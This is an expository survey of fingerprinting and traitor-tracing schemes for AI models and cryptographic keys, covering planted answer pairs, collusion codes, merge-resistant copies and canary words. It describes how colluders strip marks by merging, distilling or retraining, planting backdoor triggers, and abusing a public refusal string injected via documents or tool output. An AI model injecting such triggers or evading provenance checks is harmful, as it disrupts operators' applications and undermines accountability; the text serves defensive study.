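A developer plants a pair by training a copy to give a chosen answer to a secret question. The questions have to look ordinary, because a pirate can filter out strings of random words. But when Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) paired ordinary sentences with random answers in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, the model became noticeably worse after 256 pairs, because training had to make it respond to everyday text with very unlikely words.

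They chose answers that are unusual but still sensible:

1. A language model writes an ordinary opening of 16 tokens to serve as the question.
2. The developer ranks the possible next tokens and sets aside the likeliest ones, which together account for 80% of the probability.
3. The developer picks one of the next three tokens at random as the answer.
4. Training teaches the copy to give that answer, while keeping its weights close to the original and mixing in ordinary text.

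In one example, the question is an unfinished sentence about the vital role of proteins, and the planted answer continues it with a remark about enzymes. On average, the original model gave the chosen token a probability of only 1.4%.

With this method, Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs in the eight-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B without significantly lowering its average score on six standard tests. Researchers using earlier methods had planted at most about a hundred.

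The developer picked each planted answer at random from three candidates, so an unrelated model, trained without knowledge of that choice, has at most a one-in-three chance of giving the planted answer by luck. The chance that it matches all ten pairs is at most one in 59,000.

Pirates can weaken the pairs without comparing copies. After further training on a common set of instructions, 77% of 1,024 pairs still worked, as did just over 60% of 8,192. Adding extra instructions before each question reduced detection to about 55%, but training the copies with such instructions included brought it back above 98%. This matters for agents because their prompts usually begin with long instructions and tool descriptions.

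### Several copies behind one service

Suppose three licensees compare their copies' answers to every question and use the majority answer. If each planted question-answer pair is in only one copy, the other two copies always outvote it. Nasery and colleagues therefore add each pair to each copy at random, with a fixed probability p. When a suspect service gives a planted answer, every copy that holds that pair gets a point. After asking all the questions, the tracer names the copy with the most points.

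The test used 2,048 copies, coalitions of three and p = 0.243. When their copies disagreed, the colluders gave the majority answer, gave the minority answer, or refused to respond. Detection became nearly perfect once there were more than 2,048 different pairs, or about 500 in each copy. The study doesn't describe training 2,048 separate models, so the test presumably simulated the assignment and scoring.

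So many pairs are necessary because the three colluders have few in common. All three hold a given pair with a probability of 0.243³, or 1.4%, so they share only about 29 of the 2,048 pairs. If they refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree, the tracer sees only those 29. Each colluder then has 29 points, while an innocent licensee has about seven.

The colluders can do better by also giving some of the planted answers that only one of them holds. In the strongest attack that Nasery and colleagues considered, they use equal numbers of these answers from each colluder. Each such answer adds a point to just one colluder, but also to about a quarter of the innocent licensees. The innocent licensees' scores rise and vary more, so one of them is more likely to have the highest score.

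The tracer in this scheme always names someone, even if the coalition is larger than expected. To protect innocent licensees, a company would have to add a threshold below which the tracer accuses no one, as Tardos's method does.

### How the number of pairs grows

The guarantee assumes that if all the colluders' copies give the same answer, the service passes it on. This is the marking assumption applied to answers. For c colluders among n copies and a failure probability of ε, Nasery and colleagues proved that a total number of pairs on the order of

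2ᶜ · cᶜ⁺¹ · log(n/ε)

is enough to name at least one colluder.

This grows far faster than c², the rate for a Tardos code. In the proof, each copy holds a given pair with probability 1/(2c), so the chance that all the colluders hold the same pair is 1 in 216 for three colluders and about 1 in ten trillion for ten. A Tardos code avoids this steep drop by varying the probability from position to position.

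The next table applies the constants from both proofs to a thousand licensees and a one-in-a-million error limit. The last column uses the symmetric score with the constant 23.79.

| Colluders | Planted pairs in total | Planted pairs in each copy | Positions in a Tardos code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,700 | 690 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 55,500 | 9,300 | 4,400 |
| 4 | 1.4 million | 175,000 | 7,900 |
| 5 | 43 million | 4.3 million | 12,300 |

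If each copy has room for 24,576 pairs, the guarantee covers three colluders but not four. The guarantee is also very conservative. For 2,048 copies and a failure rate of one in a hundred, the proof requires about 33,500 pairs against three colluders, about 16 times as many as were needed in the test.

A company could instead assign the pairs with Tardos's biases and use his scoring. Each copy would then hold about half of the pairs, so the code for five colluders would put roughly 6,200 in each copy. Nasery and colleagues did not test this. A weakness is that a pair lost during further training looks exactly like a pair the copy never held, so the tracer would read a false 0 instead of a gap.

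In response to the steep growth, they argue that a coalition that runs c models for every question pays c times as much for computing, so they expect only small coalitions to be worthwhile. This is reasonable for pirates who sell a cheap service, but it doesn't apply to colluders who average the weights of their copies, because the averaged model costs no more to run than one copy.

### Why a merged model can break the marking assumption

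Colluders who average the weights of several copies of a neural network get a new network, which may give answers that none of the copies gave. This differs from splicing a film, where every scene still comes from one of the colluders' copies.

For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Both weights are 1 in copy A and −1 in copy B. Both copies return 1 for the input 1, so the copies agree and colluders should be unable to change the answer. But averaging their weights produces a copy with two weights of 0, which returns 0. Two large networks can likewise learn the same planted answer in different ways that cancel out when somebody averages their weights.

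Nasery and colleagues only tested merging one marked copy with an unmarked model. When they averaged a copy equally with the original Llama model, 74% of 1,024 pairs survived, compared with 61% for Llama's instruction-trained version. When the marked copy contributed only a fifth of the weights, about 12% or fewer survived. This suggests that a pair held by one of two colluders might often survive averaging, while a pair held by one of five usually would not. But merging with a second marked copy could give different results, because that copy's own planted answers can interfere.

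*BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) averaged marked copies of a model in federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. A coordinator combines their updates and returns a copy to each participant. When the marks were ordinary planted answers, averaging two copies removed much of the mark and barely affected the model's normal work.

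### Training copies to survive averaging

BlackCATT uses the same 250 trigger images for every participant's copy but trains each copy to give them its own set of labels. One copy might label a patch of coloured noise "dog" and another "ship". The labels form a Tardos code with as many symbols as the classifier has categories. The tracer reads the labels by submitting the images to a suspicious service.

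The coordinator has every copy, so it can simulate the attack during training. While it trains a participant's mark, it averages that copy with each of five others and adjusts the weights so that each average gives one of the two copies' assigned labels. It also slightly alters the trigger images to help the copies learn their labels. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues measure the share of trigger images for which a merged model still gives a label that none of the colluders had.

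The tests used image classifiers with 20 participants and 100 random coalitions of each size. At the end of training, the tracer identified a member of every pair. For coalitions of five, it identified a member every time with one network and 100 image categories, but identified no one in 54% of coalitions with another network and ten categories. The marks also mostly survived when colluders took whole layers from different copies instead of averaging the copies.

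A participant can also steal the model before training ends. The 100-category network was already 68.9% accurate after 250 rounds, compared with 70.2% after 1,500. When two participants leaked the early version, the tracer missed them 72% of the time with the final trigger images, but 8% with the images from round 250. The coordinator should therefore keep every version of the images.

The limit on false accusations depends on the assumption that the trigger images contain no information about which labels belong to them. Changing the images during training weakens this assumption, as Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues acknowledge. They saw no false accusations with the limit set at one in a million, but such tests can't measure so rare an event, so they raised the limit to 10%. Tracing then identified an innocent participant after at most 4.2% of leaks, and wrongly linked 8.4% of unrelated models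 to a participant. Both rates are within the 10% limit, but they don't establish that the one-in-a-million limit holds.

Some developers instead build copies that stop working when anyone merges them. This defence doesn't work in federated learning, because participants have to combine their updates.

### Patterns in the weights

Tracing from the weights avoids part of the problem. *ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) stores one version of its mark in 4,800 numbers that rescale signals inside a classifier. To read each bit, the tracer multiplies these numbers by fixed random values, adds the results and checks whether the total is positive or negative.

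Averaging two copies also averages their totals. If the totals are +0.8 and +0.3, the merged copy has +0.55, and the bit is unchanged. So plain averaging cannot reverse a bit that both copies carry. The toy network failed because it multiplied its weights together, whereas this reading method only adds them.

Planting the bits is less reliable. With ten recipients, about 12% to 15% of the bits in an unmerged copy were wrong. In averaged pairs, 11% to 14% of the bits that should have matched both copies were wrong, so most of the errors seem to come from imperfect planting rather than merging.

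Karim and colleagues tested two classifiers, one that recognises interference with satellite navigation and one for everyday images. Ten simulated monitoring stations trained the navigation classifier together. Each station's copy carried a 512-bit Tardos codeword designed for two colluders. When the researchers averaged every pair of copies, the tracer caught a member of 712 of the 720 pairs and named no innocent station. Larger coalitions were harder to trace. With a looser test for accusations, the tracer caught 95% of three-member coalitions for the navigation classifier and 75% for the image classifier. With eight members, it caught 15% for the navigation classifier and none for the image classifier.

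Another version hides 2,048 bits in how the network internally represents certain test inputs. It traced every tested coalition of up to five stations. It traced coalitions of eight in 76% of cases for navigation and in every case for images, but there were only ten stations, so only two innocent ones could have been wrongly accused. The extra marks lowered the copies' accuracy by 4.5 to 6 percentage points.

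The proof about innocent stations assumes that an innocent station's secret codeword is independent of the bits in the leaked copy. Like Tardos's own limit on false accusations, it does not require the marking assumption. Karim and colleagues allowed at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming an innocent station per investigation, and all 880 copies and mixtures in the main test met that limit. By contrast, a scheme modelled on DeepMarks, an early proposal to put anti-collusion codes in weights, relies on the tracer reading every bit correctly, and it named innocent stations in half of the coalitions.

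The guarantee of catching a colluder is harder to apply. For the 512-bit code, it keeps missed accusations below 1% if reading errors occur independently in 4% of positions. Karim and colleagues found 11% to 14% of shared bits wrong after averaging. They caution that this measurement can't be used as the error rate in a model of independent errors, but it gives little reason to assume that 4% holds in practice.

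Even a correct trace identifies only a copy. The server that issued the copies also holds all of them, so the method cannot distinguish a leak by a station from a leak by the server.

### Fingerprints for large language models

Liu, Shin and Wang developed PPMoE for language models that contain many specialised subnetworks, called experts. For each token, a component called the router selects a few experts. In a marked copy, putting a secret phrase before a question makes the router select an unusual expert, which stands for one symbol of the licensee's codeword.

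The owner trains a small add-on to the weights for each possible symbol at each position in a codeword. With four symbols and 16 positions, 64 add-ons are enough for 4.3 billion codewords. Instead of training a separate model for each licensee, the owner makes a copy by adding the 16 that spell out the licensee's codeword. In tests with two models, this took between 0.6 and 3.2 seconds on a desktop computer.

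The tracer read every symbol correctly from the weights of unmodified copies of five models with up to 30 billion parameters. From generated text alone, it recovered 234 of 240 complete codewords. The copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on four kinds of task. The marks also worked with five unfamiliar sets of instructions of up to 236 tokens, though a coding agent's instructions can be much longer.

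When colluders average their copies, they also average the add-ons. Suppose three licensees collude, and at some position two of them hold symbol 2 and one holds symbol 0. The tracer then finds two thirds of the add-on for symbol 2 and one third of the add-on for symbol 0. As with averaged recordings, these shares reveal far more than a single symbol would. This table gives the largest coalitions from which the tracer named at least one member in every trial:

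| Symbols | Positions | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 3 | none |
| 4 | 16 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 32 | 100 | 20 | 8 |
| 16 | 12 | 100 | 64 | 20 |

The two entries of 100 are less impressive than they look because all 100 licensees took part, so no innocent licensee could be accused. The results for 10,000 licensees are more informative.

PPMoE draws its codewords in the style of Tardos, but the proofs for binary Tardos codes require thousands of positions for such coalitions, so they give no useful guarantee for codes of 8 to 32 positions. These short codes work here because equal averaging preserves the shares. Liu, Shin and Wang did not test colluders who mix their copies in unequal proportions, take different layers from different copies, or subtract one copy from another to isolate the add-ons. They also tested collusion only when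 the tracer had access to the weights, so it is unclear whether the tracer could catch a coalition that offers its merged model as an online service.

They did prove a minimum length. To identify every member of every coalition, a code must be long enough to produce at least as many different sets of shares as there are possible coalitions. For eight colluders among 10,000 licensees, the code with four symbols and 16 positions easily passes this test, with about 3 × 10³⁵ possible results for 2.5 × 10²⁷ coalitions. But passing doesn't ensure that each coalition produces a different result, and in the experiments the code could trace only five colluders reliably.

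In *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) hide each user's mark in rows of the table that turns tokens into numbers. They add noise to the unmarked rows so that the marked ones don't stand out to colluders. This makes it harder to remove the marks selectively, but colluders can still average or splice their copies without knowing where the marks are.

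### What the guarantees rest on

| Scheme | Proved | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted pairs | How many pairs are enough for a given coalition | Near-perfect detection of three colluders among 2,048 copies | The service passes on unanimous answers, and every planted pair still works |
| BlackCATT | Tardos's limit on false accusations, if images and labels are independent | Every pair caught; up to 54% of coalitions of five missed | An honest coordinator, and merged models that usually give a colluder's label |
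| ZK-Trace | A limit on false accusations for any bits the tracer reads; a limit on missed ones for independent errors | 712 of 720 averaged pairs traced | Innocent codewords are independent of the leaked bits |
| PPMoE | A minimum code length for identifying all colluders | Five colluders traced among 10,000 licensees with the standard code | Equal averaging, and a secret original model |

The guarantees that protect innocent licensees are stronger than those for catching guilty ones. Catching guilty licensees depends on the shared marks surviving, and no proof shows whether planted answers in a large network survive when someone averages the weights of its copies. The evidence on this comes from experiments with small image classifiers.

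### Removing a mark altogether

The people running a suspicious service can record any question the owner asks it, share the question with other licensees and train their copies to forget the answer. Nasery and colleagues therefore advise owners to assume that a question-and-answer pair is useless after one test.

Tracing a coalition quickly uses up even a large supply of pairs. In the test with three colluders, each trace needed about 500 pairs per copy, so a copy with room for 24,576 could support about 49 traces. *iSeal* (2025) splits the fingerprint between the model and an external module, so that colluders who share known questions and answers do not have everything they need to train the mark away. It also accepts answers similar to the expected ones, in case the colluders reword them.

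Pirates can also distil the leaked model into a new one. In Karim and colleagues' tests, this erased the pattern in the weights and reduced classifiers' accuracy to about 80%, from 93% for navigation and 85% for images. The marks in the network's internal representations survived in all 20 runs when the new model copied those representations, but in none of 20 when it copied only the outputs. Liu, Shin and Wang exclude large-scale distillation from their threat model because they expect it to cost a thief about as much as developing a model legitimately. Their reasoning is more plausible for a thief who wants a free copy of a large language model than for a well-funded competitor.

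## Markers and keys that switch behaviour on or off

A leaked copy of a model works for whoever has it, even if it is marked. A company can instead give each customer a key that the agent needs to run or to use a certain capability. If every customer's key is different, a leaked key also identifies the customer who was given it. Cryptographers have worked on such keys since 1994, and their proofs are stronger than any available for AI models.

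### Different keys for the same content

A pay-television provider has to let a million subscribers watch the same broadcast. If they all had the same key, a pirate decoder would point to nobody. If they all had unrelated keys, the provider would have to lock every programme a million times. Chor, Fiat and Naor (1994), in *Tracing Traitors*, found schemes between these extremes. One of their designs works like this for coalitions of up to three:

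1. The provider scrambles a programme with a fresh content key and splits that key into many parts. A decoder needs all of them.
2. Each part has 18 possible subscriber keys. The provider broadcasts the part 18 times, locked with a different one of these keys each time.
3. Every subscriber holds one randomly assigned key for each part, so every subscriber can recover the content key.
4. To test a pirate decoder, the provider replaces the 18 locked copies of one part with junk, one after another, until the decoder fails. The last copy replaced was one that the decoder could open, which reveals a key inside it.
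5. The provider repeats this for every part and accuses the subscriber whose keys match most often.

At least one of three colluders must have supplied at least a third of the keys found. An innocent subscriber has the same key as any of the three in only about one part in six, so with enough parts the provider can tell that colluder from an innocent subscriber. The provider only needs to see whether the picture appears, without opening the decoder.

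Marking films works only if pirates can't find the marks their copies share. Colluders who hold keys can compare them and see every match, but to change a shared key they would have to guess a cryptographic key that none of them received. Leaving the shared key out would make their decoder useless. This security requires a long broadcast. Boneh and Naor's scheme has much shorter broadcasts, because each uses only one position of the code, but it needs a robust code.

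Tracing a key doesn't protect what it unlocks. A subscriber can record a programme and share the recording. Similarly, if a key unlocks a model's weights on a customer's computer, the customer can leak the unlocked weights without the key. Traceable keys are therefore better suited to a service that requires the key for every use.

### Programs that carry a mark

Suppose a payment service wants to deal only with the company's agents. It sends an agent a random number, and the agent has to return the right answer. A *pseudorandom function* determines that answer. This is a formula whose results look random to anyone without its secret key. Encryption and message authentication use such functions too.

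In a *traceable* pseudorandom function, each customer gets a differently marked key, but all the keys give the same answers except on a negligible share of inputs. If colluders build a program from their keys, a tracer can test the program and identify at least one colluder.

The definition depends on which programs count as worth tracing. Earlier work on marked programs considered only those that reproduced the function's exact answer for more than half of all inputs. A program that returned only the first half of every answer would not have counted, even though it might be enough to break into some services. Goyal and colleagues therefore proposed a broader test in 2021. A program counts as useful if it can tell the function's answers to random inputs from random strings with a probability of at least ½ + ε, where ε is a margin the tracer chooses.

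They built one traceable function that is secure against an attacker with a single marked key. Its security relies on the difficulty of *learning with errors*, which means solving many linear equations whose results contain small random errors. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot do this efficiently. But Maitra and Wu (2022) point out in *Traceable PRFs* that anyone with two marked keys can recover the original, unmarked key and use it to build a program that works perfectly and cannot be traced to anyone.

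A toy example shows how a second key can expose the master key. Suppose the company makes each customer's key by multiplying the customer's number by a secret step and adding the secret master key. Customer 5 has the key 67, which fits countless combinations of step and master key. Customer 6 has the key 78. By comparing keys, they can work out that the step is 78 − 67, or 11, and the master key is 67 − (5 × 11), or 12. The real scheme is far more complicated, but two customers can still combine their keys to find the master key, which neither could find alone.

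Goyal and colleagues also built a function that withstands an attacker who holds many keys. It relies on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. This tool is much more powerful than learning with errors. Yang and colleagues had already achieved collusion resistance under the older, narrower definition, using standard lattice assumptions, which include learning with errors.

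### Withstanding any number of keys

Maitra and Wu combine the fragile single-key function with a fingerprinting code:

1. The company creates a separate traceable function for each position of the code, and two marked keys for each function, one for the symbol 0 and one for the symbol 1.
2. Each customer receives one key per position, as the customer's codeword dictates.
3. To answer a challenge, the customer's program computes every function and combines the results with XOR, which compares binary strings digit by digit and writes a 1 where they differ.
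4. To trace a pirate program, the company tests it once for each position, reads a 0 or a 1 each time and passes the resulting word to the code's tracing rule.

The company can test one position at a time because XOR is easy to undo. Suppose three functions answer a challenge with 1011, 0110 and 0101, which combine to give 1000. To test the first position, the company takes either 1011 or a random string and combines it with 0110 and 0101. The result is the correct answer, 1000, if the company started with 1011, and random otherwise. A program that can tell correct combined answers from random ones can therefore recognise the first function's answers, so the single-key tracer can read the mark at that position.

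Suppose customers A and B, with codewords 011010 and 001110, pool their keys. They hold both keys at positions 2 and 4, so they can break those two functions completely. This doesn't matter, because the marking assumption already lets them write either symbol there. At the other four positions they have only one key, so the single-key guarantee still holds and the tracer reads the symbol they share. The company must issue exactly the same key every time it marks a function with the same symbol. Otherwise A and B could hold two different versions of a key even where their codewords agree.

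The marking assumption thus holds as long as a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. The coalition cannot erase positions either, since a program that lacks one of the functions cannot be used to distinguish right answers from random ones. Older tracing schemes that combine fingerprinting codes directly with encryption catch only devices whose success rate exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, while Maitra and Wu's scheme has no such threshold.

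Their guarantee covers coalitions of any size, up to every customer at once, so the code's length grows with the square of the number of customers. This table applies the proved constant of 23.79 and a one-in-a-million limit on accusing anyone innocent:

| Customers | Largest coalition covered | Marked keys per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All 10 | 38,000 |
| 100 | All 100 | 4.4 million |
| 1,000 | All 1,000 | 490 million |
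| 1,000 | 10 | 49,000 |

The program also has to compute that many functions for every answer. Maitra and Wu acknowledge the long keys as a limitation. The answers stay short, unlike those in an earlier scheme by Yang and colleagues. That scheme joined the functions' outputs end to end, so its answers grew with the number of customers, and it could not trace a program that dropped part of the output.

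### Attackers who watch the tracer

An attacker can learn from the company's reactions. The attacker might release a working pirate program, see which account the company closes, then release slightly worse versions until the company stops reacting. The point at which the company stops could reveal something about the secret tracing key.

Maitra and Wu prevent this in the single-key case by having the company first check whether a program works well enough to trace. Suppose the company wants to trace every program that recognises correct answers at least 60% of the time. With the security setting λ = 40, it runs 4,000 random trials and accuses nobody unless the program is right in more than 55% of them. If the program passes, the company runs a more sensitive tracer that can handle success rates as low as 52.5%. Attackers could estimate a program's success rate themselves, so they learn nothing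 new from the company's reaction.

With several keys, the fingerprinting code also has to withstand these experiments. The codes available to Maitra and Wu withstood only a number of attempts fixed in advance, and the keys get longer as that number rises. They left a code that withstands unlimited attempts as an open problem.

### From keys to models

These proofs concern encryption and pseudorandom functions, not language models. A pseudorandom function has one correct answer to every input, which the company can compute to check a suspicious program, whereas a language model can answer a request in many acceptable ways. Cohen and colleagues' theorem does apply to language models, but their marks only trace text and don't switch anything on or off.

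A company can require a traceable key to use a model. If the model runs on the company's servers, customers can't use it without passing the key check. Customers who have the weights can remove the check, because it is only software around the model. A developer who wants a switch that stays with the weights has to train it into them, for example by teaching the model to unlock a capability or refuse to work when it reads a secret phrase.

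The developer can plant the same phrase in every copy or a different one in each:

| | One trigger for all copies | A different trigger for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| What comparing copies reveals | Nothing about the trigger | That the copies differ, and possibly where |
| If someone publishes a trigger | It works on every copy | It works on one copy |
| What the published trigger says about the leaker | Nothing | Which copy it belongs to |
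| What the developer has to replace | Every copy | One copy |

A trigger that every copy shares is like a position where all codewords have the same symbol. Attackers can't find it by comparing copies, but the developer can't use it to identify anyone either. A developer could try to balance the two by planting each trigger in only some copies, chosen with a collusion-secure code as with the planted questions and answers. Any coalition's copies would then probably share some triggers that comparison doesn't reveal.

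This works better for an off switch than for an unlocking phrase. The developer can keep an off switch secret until they need it, although anyone who records its use then knows it. Customers have to know an unlocking phrase to use it, so colluders can pool their phrases and publish one that many innocent customers also have.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if secure digital signatures exist, a developer can hide a trigger in a classifier so that no efficient observer who can query both the altered classifier and the original can find an input on which they differ. The theorem compares one altered model with its original, so it doesn't address what holders of differently marked copies could learn by pooling their triggers or comparing weights.

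### Canary words and a public test string

The markers that developers have put into AI applications are much simpler. A *canary word* is a unique word that a developer adds to an agent's hidden instructions and that should never appear in its answers. LangChain's *Rebuff* describes how the security tool Rebuff adds such a word to a prompt and checks the output for it. If the word appears, someone has probably manipulated the model into revealing its instructions, and the application can block the answer. According to Rebuff's page on the software registry npm, the tool also stores a numerical summary of the request to recognise similar ones later. The same page describes Rebuff as a prototype that can't provide complete protection.

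Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested Rebuff and a similar tool, Vigil, on an agent that answers questions about documents. They collected 11,000 requests that had made the agent reveal its instructions. They concluded that the canary checks in both tools were not effective at detecting such leaks, and proposed improvements. Any check for an exact word can miss a leak, because an agent can reveal most of its instructions without repeating that word.

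A company could give each customer's agent a different canary word, so that published instructions could be traced to the account they came from. But if two customers obtain their instructions and compare them, they will find that the canary is the only difference and can delete it. Hiding a codeword in the phrasing of the instructions would be safer, but a code proven to work when two of a thousand customers collude needs about 2,000 positions, and few prompts are long enough for that.

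Anthropic's test string for Claude is an example of a trigger that works everywhere. Claude's API can cut an answer short with a refusal when a safety filter intervenes, and developers need to check that their applications can handle this. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* therefore gave them a fixed string that produced a refusal on demand. The string was public and the same for every account.

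Anyone who could get the string into something Claude would read could thus stop it from answering. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, warned that the string could arrive in a support ticket, a retrieved document or a tool's output. It would then keep causing refusals until the application removed it from the conversation history. A user could also plant it to stop an automated compliance check. Since only Claude reacted to the string, someone could also use it to find out which company's model an application used.

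*Blocking Claude* describes adding the test string to every page of a blog in the hope of reducing spam written by language models. According to Frichette, Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and the current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* no longer lists it. The string worked as designed, but Anthropic could not control who used it. A separate test string for each account would have limited the damage, because a string planted on a public website would have affected only one customer.

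### Copies that stop working when merged

A developer can also design a copy to become less useful if its holder alters it. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) built copies of an image generator that work normally on their own but produce badly damaged pictures when someone merges the copies.

Each copy has a small extra module in the part of the network that produces the final image. The module's settings hide a 48-bit fingerprint in every image. Before releasing a copy, the developer rearranges the module in a way that depends on the user. This involves reordering its internal channels, rescaling some numbers while compensating elsewhere, and reversing some signs in pairs, none of which changes the images.

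Averaging the rearranged settings can make them cancel out, as in the toy network with two weights. In that example, the cancellation destroyed a mark the developer wanted to keep, but Fei and colleagues use it to destroy the merged model.

The main tests used Stable Diffusion v2, a model that turns descriptions into pictures. They measured image quality with FID, a score of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better. The original model scored 23.3 and a fingerprinted copy 24.0. Averaging two copies gave a score of 23.6 without the rearrangement and 79.5 with it. Merged copies from four earlier fingerprinting schemes scored between 23.7 and 27.8, so colluders who merged those copies still had a good model.

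The pictures stayed badly damaged when the colluders combined 3, 5, 10 or 20 copies. Even a mixture with 90% of one copy and 10% of another was much worse than either copy alone. Fei and colleagues also tried three other ways of combining two copies, including choosing each number at random from one copy or the other, and none produced usable pictures.

Fei and colleagues prefer this to a tracing code because existing model fingerprints may have too few bits for such a code, and because a tracer can act only after the colluders have made their model. The first reason holds for a 48-bit fingerprint. Even at the best possible rate and with no allowance for errors, tracing two colluders among a thousand customers takes about 40 positions, and tracing three takes about 100.

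But their measurements also suggest that a longer code might work. This table compares how well the merged model's fingerprint matched each colluder's with the match expected if every bit were decided by majority vote:

| Copies merged | Expected from a majority vote | Measured across four schemes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 71.5–77.1% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 66.7–71.3% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 60.8–63.5% |
| 20 | 58.8% | 56.0–58.9% |

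The close agreement suggests that bits shared by all the colluders usually survive. Majority voting is one of the easier strategies to trace, so a developer who could fit a longer code into the images might be able to identify the colluders. Fei and colleagues plan to evaluate such codes.

The second reason matters most when a single leak does all the damage, as with a model's weights. Disabling the merged copy prevents that leak, while tracing only shows who was responsible. The colluders can still leak a single unmerged copy, but it will carry its fingerprint. In pictures from intact copies, the detector read 99.6% of the bits correctly and almost always identified the right copy among 10,000.

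The evidence that merging fails is experimental. The rearrangement provably leaves each copy's pictures unchanged, but colluders might try to undo it by aligning their copies before merging them. Fei and colleagues analyse how complex this would be, but they do not reduce it to a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Researchers have also developed methods for aligning separately trained networks so that they can be merged.

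The defence also doesn't affect colluders who keep their copies separate and combine only the outputs, for example by returning the majority answer.
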